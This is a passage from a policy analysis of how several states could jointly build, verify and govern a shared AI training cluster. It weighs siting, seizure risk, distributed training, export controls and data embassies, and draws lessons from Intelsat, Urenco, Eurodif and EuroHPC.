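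Baker and colleagues would limit verification to work that uses thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement. A charter could add a fixed list of permitted tests and a date for deleting the records. Deleting them sooner would protect users better but leave less time to find violations that early tests missed.

### If the members build the cluster together

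Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the pool. They think rules about computation in one another's data centres can't be verified today, but probably could be after five years of serious effort. A shared cluster has features of both cases. The members run it together, but the host could still deceive the others, and most earlier joint institutions had less at stake.

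Building the cluster together would remove several practical difficulties. The members could install the taps and meters before the first chip arrived, and supervise the recording of permitted work that Kimpson's method requires. They could also choose software that always adds numbers in a predictable order, and put rules about logs and stored records into the operator's contract.

If the members jointly owned the training code, they would also have fewer secrets to protect, and their inspectors could read the code directly. Sealed reruns would then be needed only for users' conversations, techniques that the operating company brought with it, and work that belongs to one member, such as C's medical model. But every inspector who can read the code could also leak it, so some members may prefer sealed checks for the joint run as well.

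Even perfect monitoring of a cluster would reveal nothing about machines outside it. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task that requires intelligence work and records of where chips have gone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer chips could also be used to break an agreement.

### Honest declarations of dangerous work

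A successful check proves that the operator described its work truthfully, not that the work was safe. C might declare a model for designing medicines, train exactly that model and pass every rerun, and the model might still be able to design poisons. Baker and colleagues make the same point about rules in general. They say inspectors may be able to confirm that a model scored below a limit on a test, but somebody else has to show that the limit keeps people safe.

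A check can fail even when nobody is cheating. Stray radiation can flip a bit in memory, and software can misjudge an unusual case. The project will soon collapse if members treat every fault as cheating, but excusing them all would let a cheat always blame the equipment. Cankaya therefore wants a procedure that reveals more information at each stage until members can tell an error from cheating, but leaves its design to others.

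Reruns also check work only after it has been done. A sample taken a week later may expose a forbidden training run, but the operator may already have finished it and copied the model. Power meters can raise an alarm within seconds or minutes, though with much less detail. To use its stop right in time, a member would have to act on an alarm that might be false, then wait for the rerun to learn whether the alarm was correct.

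## Where the machines stand and who runs them

Even if a member acts on an alarm in time, it still has to stop machines on another country's territory. A treaty can forbid the host state from using its police, power lines or visa rules against its partners, but the host would still be able to do so.

A host might be able to seize a cluster without soldiers, by nationalising the machines, having a court freeze them, or sending the operator an order. The American order of June 2026 was a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was complying. A host that wanted control of a shared cluster could presumably act just as fast.

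### What a seizure would leave the others

A single site in one member state is the easiest to guard and inspect, but the host could take all of it at once. The other members would keep only what they held elsewhere, such as their shares of the encryption key and their power to withhold chip licences. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) sorts training projects by how many parties supply the chips and how many places the chips are in. It gives real examples of three combinations, but only a question mark for several parties with their chips in one place.

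If the members spread the machines among themselves, each host can seize only its own part. This is the reason for Forethought's rule that half the compute should be outside the United States. But the members would have to guard and inspect more buildings, and each site would normally need a complete copy of the model.

A third country has less reason to seize the cluster for its own use, especially if it makes its money from hosting and has a reputation to protect. But a powerful member could put pressure on it, and it might be a dangerous place to build. In March 2026, drones struck Amazon data centres in West Asia. Airports stopped operating and a stock market closed, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. Plan A also uses third countries, but ones chosen because they are next to a rival.

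The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy prefers remote sites, which a state could destroy with few casualties. This would help only members that have suitable weapons and are willing to attack the host's territory. Few remote places have enough spare electricity for the largest training runs. Kryś and colleagues put the demand of these runs at well over 100 megawatts, enough for around 80,000 households, and expect it to reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. The project would therefore probably need its own power station, and whoever controlled the station could also stop the machines.

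The table compares the options for three members with equal contributions.

| Location | What the host could seize | What the other members would keep |
|---|---|---|
| One member state | All the chips | Key shares, chip licences and legal claims |
| All three member states | A third of the chips and a copy of the model | Two-thirds of the chips and their own copies |
| A third country | All the chips | The same as with one member state, but all three could put pressure on the host together |
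| A remote site | All the chips, unless somebody destroys them | The same as with one member state, plus a military option for members that have the weapons |

### Training one model in several countries

Spreading the machines across sites makes sense only if they can still work on the same model. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, and a step takes seconds. Sending a trillion-weight model, which is 2 terabytes, over a 5-gigabit-per-second link would take about 53 minutes. If each step took ten seconds, distant data centres would spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

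Distributed training avoids most of this traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, the sites exchange results only occasionally:

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. It trains its copy on its own data for, say, 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. It tells a coordinating computer how much each weight has changed.
4. The coordinator combines the changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site.

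Suppose one weight starts at 2.0. After 500 steps it has risen by 0.3 in country A, 0.1 in country B and 0.5 in country C. The average change is 0.3, so all three begin the next round at 2.3. (DiLoCo also uses the direction of earlier updates, which produces better models than plain averaging.) At ten seconds a step, each round lasts 83 minutes, so a 53-minute transfer fits if it happens in the background. Newer versions send the model in pieces, which spreads the traffic more evenly.

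Developers already train leading models in more than one data centre. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the companies have not published the distances between the data centres. Start-ups have trained much smaller models, with about 10 billion weights, using chips on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. For one of these models, the sites exchanged results only every 38 minutes. The models did worse on tests than others of their size, but the start-ups were mainly trying to show that the method worked at all.

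Google's researchers produced the best published result in April 2026, when they trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that their method, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training and matched the quality of a model trained in a single data centre. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the method was more than 20 times faster than conventional ways of synchronising distant sites.

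The loss from distance therefore seems small for a model of that size, but it is still unclear whether it would stay small for the largest models. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, the biggest models trained over the internet had used about a thousand times less compute than leading models of the time.

### What distance would do for Europe

In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) studied how distributed training could help Europe. They drew on published research, conversations with experts and their own estimates of compute and power. They conclude that distributed training would ease Europe's power shortage and political quarrels, but would not give it more chips.

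At the beginning of 2026, Europe had working chips equivalent to about 123,000 H100s, about 9% of the roughly 1.4 million in the United States. If companies and governments complete all the confirmed and likely projects, Europe will have about 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million, which would raise Europe's total to about 16% of the American one.

If each chip delivers 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as assumed earlier, all of Europe's chips at the start of 2026 would have needed about 235 days for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The 2030 stock would need nine days. A real project would take longer, because both figures assume that the chips do nothing else and that the distance between them doesn't slow training. But Andersson Lipcsey and Negele argue that without distributed training, most of Europe's clusters would be too small to take part in such a run.

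Power companies are also more willing to supply several small sites than one enormous one, and applications in different countries can proceed at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the head of NextEra, the largest utility in the United States, said some places there could readily support 1 gigawatt but that 5 gigawatts would "take some work".

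More governments would have a data centre to show their voters, and they could also keep more control. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes a collaboration between GENCI, France's public supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on methods that let national computing centres join a shared training run without giving up control of their data or machines, including the ability to stop taking part.

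### When one country stops its share

Suppose countries A, B and C each supply a third of the chips for a 90-day run, and C wants to stop on day 30. C can shut down its share by opening its own circuit breakers, without a kill switch or a vote. What happens in A and B then depends on the software.

Earlier versions of DiLoCo wait for every site, so C's withdrawal would stall the whole run until somebody changed the settings. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a version whose coordinator waits only for a minimum number of sites and leaves out any that don't report. A and B can then carry on without C if the minimum is two, but C can still stall the run if it is three.

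They would have 60 days of work left and two-thirds of the chips, so they would need 90 more days and finish on day 120, a month later than if C had stayed. The delay depends on the share of chips that leaves. A country with a tenth of the chips would delay the run by about a week, while one with half would delay it by two months. C could also rejoin, because a returning site receives the updates it has missed.

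The minimum number of sites is in effect a voting rule, but whoever runs the coordinator could change it in a few minutes. Even if C hosted the coordinator and switched it off, A and B could set up another, because both have a copy of the model. To stop them, C would need some control over their data centres, such as a chip licence that required C's signature.

Google's engineers designed the system this way because big clusters break down often. In their simulation of 2.4 million chips, training continued 99% of the time when the chips were divided into four independent groups, compared with 42% for a single group. Their real experiments used thousands of chips. The same design would also keep a run going after a government withdraws, so the members would have to decide whether they cared more about reliability or about each government's power to stop the run by withdrawing.

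The other difficulty is that each site holds a copy of the model. If C left on day 30, it would take a partly trained model with it and could finish the run alone in another 180 days. A seizure would have the same result. With three sites, no host could deprive its partners of the model, but any host might be able to take a copy. This should suit members that mainly fear exclusion, as Europe did in June 2026. Members that fear the spread of a dangerous model would be better off with one well-guarded site, or with protected hardware that kept the weights encrypted at all three.

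### The operator's nationality

Governments other than the host can also give the operator orders. International law lets a state claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad, and both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to give the government data even if it is stored in other countries.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined how far this authority might reach. Using public sources, they recorded 775 existing or planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud services, and used the size of the investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

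| Home of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The country where the data centre stands | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other countries | 12% | Almost none | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fairly few of the projects, but they run many of the largest. Richardson and colleagues combined their result of 48% with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% to that 54% gives 76%, the share over which the US government might claim some legal authority.

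The figure is rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, many of the projects were only plans, and China publishes little about its data centres. The share would stay at 48% if none of the unknown operators were American, but would rise to about 75% if American companies had the same share of investment in those projects as in the ones with known operators. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, since an American order to a company in France would work only if the company obeyed and the French government allowed it to.

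Suppose the members of a joint project put their cluster in France. If they hire a French operator, the French government controls both the building and the company. If they hire an American operator, the US government could order the company to stop work or lock out certain users, and the French government could still send in the police. France would find it harder to exclude its partners, because it would need people who knew how to run the machines, but a second government could interrupt the work. The members could reduce this risk by training a reserve team from several countries to take over if that happened.

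### Export licences for chips

Even a cluster with a European host and a European operator would probably use American technology. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project whose chips they could identify used American-designed GPUs.

American export rules can apply to these chips for as long as they exist. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the rules may cover how owners use, store and dispose of chips, and how they move them within a country. Some also apply to chips that other countries make with American technology, even if the chips never enter the United States. No one may use, finance, move or service a chip if they know that someone has broken the rules over it or is about to.

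This gives the United States power over the cluster that the members could not vote to remove. If a host seized the machines and broke the terms of their licence, the chips would keep working, but a company that repaired them would risk American penalties. The same rules could stop the members from moving their chips to another country, since that might require a new licence. The members couldn't easily avoid American rules by buying Chinese chips either, because the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using certain advanced Chinese chips without permission could also break American law.

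The terms can change as well. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration adopted a rule that rationed advanced chips among countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would repeal it, but by February 2026 it had not repealed it. Morgan Lewis warns companies against relying on non-enforcement in their long-term plans, because any administration could start enforcing the rule.

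Export controls have worked against companies. In July 2025, one exporter agreed to pay $140 million over sales that it had reason to know were illegal. But the United States doesn't appear to have used export controls to shut down a foreign data centre that was already running, and doing so would be slow. The controls protect the members against every host except the United States. If the United States seized the cluster, the nearest equivalent would be for the Netherlands to withhold its chip-making machines.

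### Data embassies

The data embassy, a data centre that one country controls on another's territory, is the legal tool closest to a foreign-owned cluster. Estonia created the first in Luxembourg after years of Russian cyberattacks. The centre holds copies of important government records and can run essential services if the systems in Estonia fail.

Ordinary diplomatic law didn't cover such a building, so the two countries wrote a new treaty. Estonia and Luxembourg's *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, which they signed in June 2017, has these main terms:

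- Luxembourg's police, courts and army may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency.
- Nobody may search or confiscate the data, and Estonia's equipment is immune from every legal process.
- Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own, and may not censor or restrict their communications.
- A tribunal of three arbitrators settles disputes that the two countries can't resolve by negotiation.
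- Either country may leave with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg must hand over the data and equipment to Estonia's representative.

The treaty has achieved its purpose so far. e-Estonia's *Data Embassy* describes the centre as fully under Estonian control. Monaco, which has no more than 2 square kilometres of territory, signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Neither arrangement seems to have faced a serious dispute, so nobody knows how well the immunities would protect a centre if its host turned hostile. Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) summarises a legal study that finds unresolved concerns about how to put the model into practice and examines other countries' obligations to such a centre, including protecting it from physical attacks and hacking.

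An AI cluster would put much more strain on a treaty like this. Luxembourg would gain almost nothing by confiscating the servers that hold Estonia's land registry, and Estonia would normally still have the originals. The host of a cluster could gain some of the most valuable machines and software in the world by confiscating them, and its partners might have no replacements.

Arbitration could also be too slow. Each side has two months to name an arbitrator, and either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make any missing appointments only after three months. A 90-day training run could be over before the tribunal existed. The treaty also has no clause on electricity, though it requires Luxembourg to provide the premises "in full working condition". Members of a shared cluster would want a guaranteed power supply and a tribunal they had appointed in advance.

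Immunity could make cheating easier. If C had its own inviolable hall inside a data centre in A, the host's police couldn't enter it to see whether C was training a weapon. A cluster treaty would need to keep the host's police out while letting the members' inspectors in, which Estonia and Luxembourg had no reason to consider.

Data embassies are nevertheless attracting new interest, including for AI. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) offers a framework for using them to access AI infrastructure abroad. According to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), the Abu Dhabi company G42 is trying to persuade governments to put their data in its facilities, and Saudi Arabia had drafted but not enacted a law for foreign data centres by January 2026. The options in the Saudi draft range from full autonomy for the guest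 country to arrangements in which Saudi courts would assist foreign ones, so a "data embassy" may offer much less than Estonia has.

*Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that at least 15% of countries in unstable regions will have formal agreements by 2029. *Internet Policy Review* is more sceptical, because such projects often depend on American suppliers. Microsoft, for example, helped Estonia test its model. Immunity from Luxembourg's courts would not protect Estonia if a supplier stopped sending updates.

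### Mixed staffing

The members could also staff the cluster together, with engineers from several countries on every shift. These engineers would notice unusual orders, could refuse to carry them out, and would know how to run the machines if the project had to move. A host could still replace them with its own people, though perhaps not quickly or well.

The closest test so far went badly, because the June 2026 order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. No treaty protected them, so foreign staff on a joint project might fare better. That would require a treaty that barred the host from excluding staff by nationality, and the host's courts would have to enforce it against a national security order. Bostrom's example of the 1946 law that cut Britain off from American atomic research is a reason to doubt that foreign staff would be protected.

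Mixed staffing may be more useful as a warning, because a host that planned to seize the cluster would probably want the foreign engineers out of the building first. If the charter treated their expulsion as grounds for a halt, the other members could stop renewing the chip licences the same day.

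## Lessons from jointly owned organisations

No group of states appears to have run an AI cluster under joint control, but several groups have jointly owned satellites, uranium enrichment plants or supercomputers. The table compares four of these organisations.

| | Intelsat (1964) | Urenco (1970) | Eurodif (1973) | EuroHPC (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the asset? | The members, in proportion to their payments; later Intelsat itself | Joint companies, open to the three countries on equal terms | Shareholders from several countries | The partnership, alone or with others |
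| Who held it? | An American company, as manager | The joint companies, on members' territory | France | An operator in the host country |
| How did they count votes? | By each member's use of the system | One per government, all of whom must agree | Presumably by shareholding | Half for the EU, half for the participating countries |
| Who could stop operations? | The members' committee, with a US majority until 1973 | All three governments together | France | The operator, and in practice the host |
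| What could partners see? | Technical data, except on launchers | Centrifuge designs | No enrichment technology | Audits of how the EU's computing time was used |
| Where did disputes go? | Arbitration, though the rules took time to agree | The governments, then arbitration if none objected on security grounds | Courts and negotiations | For the new AI sites, the EU's Court of Justice |

### Intelsat: a shared satellite network

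In May 1961, President Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite communications system. The United States was losing the space race to the Soviet Union but led in this technology. Officials also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own system, which would mostly have served rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees among its 15 directors, to set up the network with other countries.

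The founding agreement of August 1964 listed 19 prospective members, who would own the satellites and vote in proportion to their contributions. Negotiators based these shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic. The UK government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

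A simple majority could settle routine matters, so the United States could decide them alone as long as enough other members attended. But for 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, supporters needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. France and West Germany had 12.2 between them, so the United States could not pass these decisions with their support alone. The Europeans could block these decisions if they all voted together.

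After 60 days of deadlock, the margin required for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so with the United States they could overrule Europe. Britain had 8.4, so it could not supply the margin alone. No group could pass anything on the list without the United States.

An AI project could usefully copy this rule. Because it requires the largest member's votes plus a margin, that member always needs partners, however large its share. Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, the United States could at first meet the two-thirds requirement by itself.

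Comsat ran the satellites from day to day. It signed contracts on Intelsat's behalf, including ones for control stations in Italy and Australia, according to INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). No country's police could seize a satellite in orbit, but Comsat sent the commands and was based in the member country with the most votes. The other members had some protection, because Comsat had to give their representatives the information they needed for their work, and technicians nominated by members could help assess the designs.

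The 1964 terms were temporary. The allies expected to bargain from a stronger position once their own technology had improved, so they accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

The INTELSAT agreement (1971) made the organisation itself the owner of the satellites and capped any member's votes on its board at 40%. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three board members, regardless of their votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed at least three other board members to block the second. Comsat's management contract ended in 1979.

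The members originally committed to a single global system. From 1965 the United States reinforced this commitment by barring launches of other communications satellites from its territory, and Europe did not develop its own launcher until 1979. The permanent agreement required a member that wanted a separate system to consult Intelsat, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. National and regional satellites followed, President Reagan allowed American companies to compete in 1984, and a fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic in 1988.

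Competition forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries. Because it had to charge everyone the same rates, it also had to lower them in poor countries, where it would otherwise have charged much more. After the Cold War ended, the United States had less reason to support Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

American control of launches probably did more than the treaty to hold the single system together. Control of chips could hold a joint AI project together in the same way, but only as long as the chip-making countries wanted a single project.

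Intelsat's ownership arrangement would be harder to apply to an AI cluster. When Comsat lost its contract, the satellites stayed with Intelsat, and Comsat could not have kept copies of them. The operator of an AI cluster could leave with a copy of the model, and its former partners might never find out.

### The case for Intelsat as a model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that if governments want to build AGI jointly, Intelsat shows that a joint project can work, and on terms the US government might accept. It does not argue that states should build AGI together, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory.

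The United States could have built the satellite network alone. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the other countries had signed. But the US government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a network imposed on the world would have been poor propaganda. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival, realised they lacked the technology, and settled for access to the American system and a say in running it. Both sides therefore gained from the arrangement.

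It was also quick. The founding agreement came two years after the American law, and the satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. Forethought attributes this speed to three things: the Americans were in a hurry, they negotiated with a small group of allies instead of the United Nations, and both sides postponed their hardest disagreements. Even so, global coverage came about two years later than the founding agreement's target of 1967.

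Intelsat also gave governments a chance to steer the technology. AT&T was working on satellites in lower orbits, which would have been ready sooner but needed costly ground stations. The US government used Intelsat to secure satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, with simpler ground stations that poorer countries could afford. A joint AI project might similarly pay for safe and useful applications that companies would neglect.

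Forethought acknowledges that AI differs from satellites in ways that could make a deal easier or harder. The possible profits are far larger, so even a small share would be valuable, which could make a deal easier. The United States also needs its allies more, because it depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, but this may lead allies to hold out for better terms. AI matters more to armed forces, so the United States may be less willing to share it. Governments also have very little experience with AI, whereas by the 1960s they had decades of experience with telecommunications.

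The history is better evidence that a leading country can admit partners than that those partners can restrain it. Members made most decisions unanimously, so there is little evidence of how the voting rules would have worked against a determined United States.

The allies' bargain over timing would also be riskier with AI. In the 1960s they could accept having little voting power for a few years because the technology improved slowly and they expected to catch up. If AGI gives whoever controls it a lasting advantage, the early years may be the only ones that matter, and a promise to renegotiate later would be worth little. But Forethought points out that the United States may refuse to make such a promise if it expects its lead to grow.

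Another objection is that a shared project spreads the technology. Intelsat did this deliberately by letting its members use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties, provided they used them in equipment for the Intelsat system. But the rules excluded launchers, which could also carry nuclear warheads, so the United States could share useful technology while keeping the most dangerous part to itself.

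AI's beneficial and dangerous abilities may be harder to separate, because a model that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons. Forethought leaves open how a joint project could spread the beneficial ones while restricting the dangerous ones. Three European governments faced a similar problem in the 1970s and failed to keep their secrets.

### Urenco: shared designs and a theft

Only a small fraction of natural uranium, the form called uranium-235, can easily sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment increases that fraction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at great speed. The same machines can produce fuel for a power station or, if they enrich the uranium much further, material for a bomb.

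Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970, to develop centrifuges together. Its text, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), lets each country or its chosen companies take an equal part in the joint enterprises, which became Urenco. No government may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government with a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept.

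A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the companies and takes every decision unanimously. It gives the companies binding directives on exports, secrecy rules, the location of major plants and the transfer of information to other countries.

Any one of the three governments can therefore block a new plant or an export, but it needs the agreement of the other two to close a running plant through the committee. If an AI cluster copied this committee, each member could veto new training runs but could not, alone, stop one it had already approved. The members would need to add a separate rule that lets fewer than all of them stop a run.

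The governments also made an interim security agreement to protect the designs. The agreement, published by the Dutch government (1970), required each country to protect its partners' documents as it protected its own secrets of the same grade, and always to meet an agreed minimum standard.

These rules did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for one of the project's subcontractors, from copying centrifuge designs. His tasks included translating German design documents. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 and used the designs in its nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Bannink discusses the network in an issue of *Nuclear Monitor* about Urenco.

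The theft supports the objection that shared projects spread technology, since weak security in the Netherlands exposed German designs as well as Dutch ones. But a purely Dutch project could also have hired Khan. The case is perhaps as much a warning about subcontractors and poor vetting as about joint ownership, and an AI company working alone would face those problems too.

Stolen model weights would be usable sooner than the centrifuge designs Khan stole. Pakistan still had to buy parts, build the centrifuges and learn to run them, which took years. Someone with a readable copy of a model needs only enough chips to run it. The partners in an AI cluster would therefore have much less time to respond to a theft.

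The centrifuge partners later admitted France. In November 2003 the French company Areva arranged to take a half share in the business that develops Urenco's centrifuges, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. A later agreement, published by the UK government, created a committee of four governments. That agreement defines classified information to include anything that could be learned from the centrifuge equipment itself, so securing documents is not enough. An AI cluster needs a similarly broad rule to cover the model weights inside its working machines.

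Uranium is much easier to check than AI. Inspectors can weigh it and measure how enriched it is, so the three governments could agree not to produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs and know what would count as a breach. There is no equivalent measure of a model's abilities. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic considered a weakness in Fable 5 trivial, but it apparently led the US government to restrict the model. A cluster treaty could limit the FLOP in a training run, which inspectors can count, but that number only roughly indicates what the finished model can do.

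The treaty has nevertheless lasted. It came into force in July 1971, and the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process* (1970), lists no termination. Members could not leave for the first ten years and have since had to give a year's notice. A member that leaves must still protect secrets and accept inspections until the governments agree on new arrangements. An AI treaty should include the same duties, though the remaining members could do little if a former partner ran its copy of the model.

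Its procedure for disputes would suit a computing cluster less well. If the committee and the governments cannot settle a dispute between two members, either can ask for arbitration, but the third member can prevent it by objecting on security grounds. Nearly any serious dispute over advanced AI would involve security, so the members of a cluster might never reach arbitration.

### Eurodif: a share without the product

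France dealt with the danger of spreading uranium enrichment technology by keeping its partners away from it. Eurodif, founded in 1973, was a joint company with one large plant in France, which would supply the countries that had helped pay for it. Sweden soon withdrew, and its 10% stake went to Iran.

Iran held its stake in Eurodif through Sofidif, a joint French-Iranian company. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that lists the shares in Eurodif as 28% for France, 25% each for Italy and Sofidif, and 11% each for Belgium and Spain. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, and therefore 10% of Eurodif.

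The plant operated under French law alone, and the partners had no access to the enrichment technology. According to Arms Control Today, this greatly reduced the risk of the technology being stolen. France already had nuclear weapons, so building the plant there did not give another country the means to make them. But the partners lacked information they needed to judge major decisions, such as whether to invest in newer technology.

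In 1974 the shah of Iran lent $1 billion to France's atomic energy commission to help build the plant. The loan would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. Two years later, just as the plant was starting up, a revolution overthrew the shah. The new government had little interest in nuclear power at first, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying.

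Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. French companies went to court to seize the repayments due to Iran, a dispute covered in *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021).

By 1991 France and Iran were close to a settlement, but Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. Talks failed that July over the request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The French newspapers it cited said that Iran had no working nuclear power station and no obvious civilian use for the fuel.

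They settled at the end of the year. Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and kept its indirect stake in Eurodif. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later confirmed that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. France argued that the original supply contract had expired in 1990, and by then Iran was also under Western sanctions.

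Iranian officials cite the affair as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich its own uranium. They leave out that Iran cancelled first, which gave France a reasonable defence. Even so, Iran remained a part-owner for years with no right to the plant's output.

A partner in an AI cluster could end up in the same position. Bostrom's plan relies on investors' property rights, and Iran's rights brought it money 12 years after the cancellation, but no uranium. A government that joins a cluster to secure access to AI should therefore insist on a separate right to use the model, with terms that cover a change of government, late payments and sanctions.

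It should also try to receive something it can keep before relations break down. A country that buys reactor fuel can store several years' supply, but a country that uses a model over a network has nothing in reserve. An encrypted copy of the model on protected machines at home would be closer to a stockpile.

Eurodif also shows the risk to the host, because it had planned its plant and finances around a partner that suddenly stopped paying. If a member responsible for a fifth of an AI cluster's costs left halfway through construction, the others would have to find the money or build a smaller cluster. Intelsat had a clause under which a member that left still owed its share of the costs of existing contracts, and the remaining members took over its quota in proportion to their own.

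### EuroHPC: dividing computing time

EuroHPC is the only one of the four that shares computers. EuroHPC JU (2026) describes itself as a legal and funding body, created in 2018, through which the European Union and participating countries coordinate their supercomputing efforts and pool resources. It owns machines outright or jointly with others, but each machine is in an EU member state, where a local hosting organisation runs it.

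The EU has half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, and the participating countries share the other half in ways that depend on the subject. Each country can also veto how EuroHPC spends its contribution on applicants from that country. Under the EU's 2021 rules, a country that hosts one of the larger machines must wait at least five years after its selection before competing to host one of the next generation. This helps prevent any single host from holding most of the machines. An AI cluster with several sites could use a similar rule, though it might delay a project that needed to expand quickly where electricity was available.

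In January 2026, EU governments extended EuroHPC's work to "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for developing and running AI models. According to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026), the next generation of frontier models is expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful existing AI sites have. Negotiators had also adjusted the participating countries' voting rights to fit their new tasks (Council of the EU, 2025).

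The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. One or more participating countries must pay at least as much, and a consortium that may include private companies pays the rest and the running costs. The public funders receive computing time in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose a gigafactory has 100,000 chips, and the EU and one country each pay 17%. Each could use 17,000 chips all year or, if the operator agreed, the whole cluster for 62 days. Neither's yearly share would cover a 90-day training run on the whole cluster. Together they would have 124 days, but they could complete the run only if they agreed on the same model and the operator scheduled their time in one block.

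This division works because chip time is limited and easy to count. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that people can copy information without using it up, but can exhaust the hosting and computing capacity behind it. Members can split 365 days of computing in any ratio, but they cannot usefully give one country 17% of a model, so they need a separate agreement on who may use the model and who may hold a copy.

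The funders also form a public governance body for each gigafactory. It must approve certain deals with users from outside the EU, major changes of ownership or finance, the removal of critical equipment from the EU, and any significant change in the site's strategic purpose. Training runs do not need its approval, and the consortium otherwise manages the site. The regulation requires each site's contract to allow the EU some "scrutiny and control" to protect its strategic interests, but leaves the details to the contract.

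A member therefore has clear rights to computing time but weak ones over what others do with theirs. If a company in the consortium trained a dangerous model, a worried government would probably have to rely on the host state or on ordinary EU law. That may be acceptable among countries that already share a parliament and a court. The Court of Justice of the European Union would hear disputes over a gigafactory's contract, and EU member states have long accepted its authority. A cluster that included the United States, Japan or China would have no such court.

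The regulation also allows a gigafactory to have sites in several countries if one consortium runs them as a single system and at least one site is large enough to count as a gigafactory by itself. The consortium's agreement must specify each host's responsibilities. This is a useful precedent for a distributed AI cluster, although it covers costs and liability, not what happens if one host seizes its part.

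EuroHPC treats the spread of technology mostly as a benefit. The EU may give some of its computing time free to European projects that build open frontier models, which they must make widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. This policy could help a small country that cannot afford its own model. Applying it to a model that members considered dangerous would be reckless, since nobody can recall released weights.

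## Lessons from arrangements that need two or more parties to act

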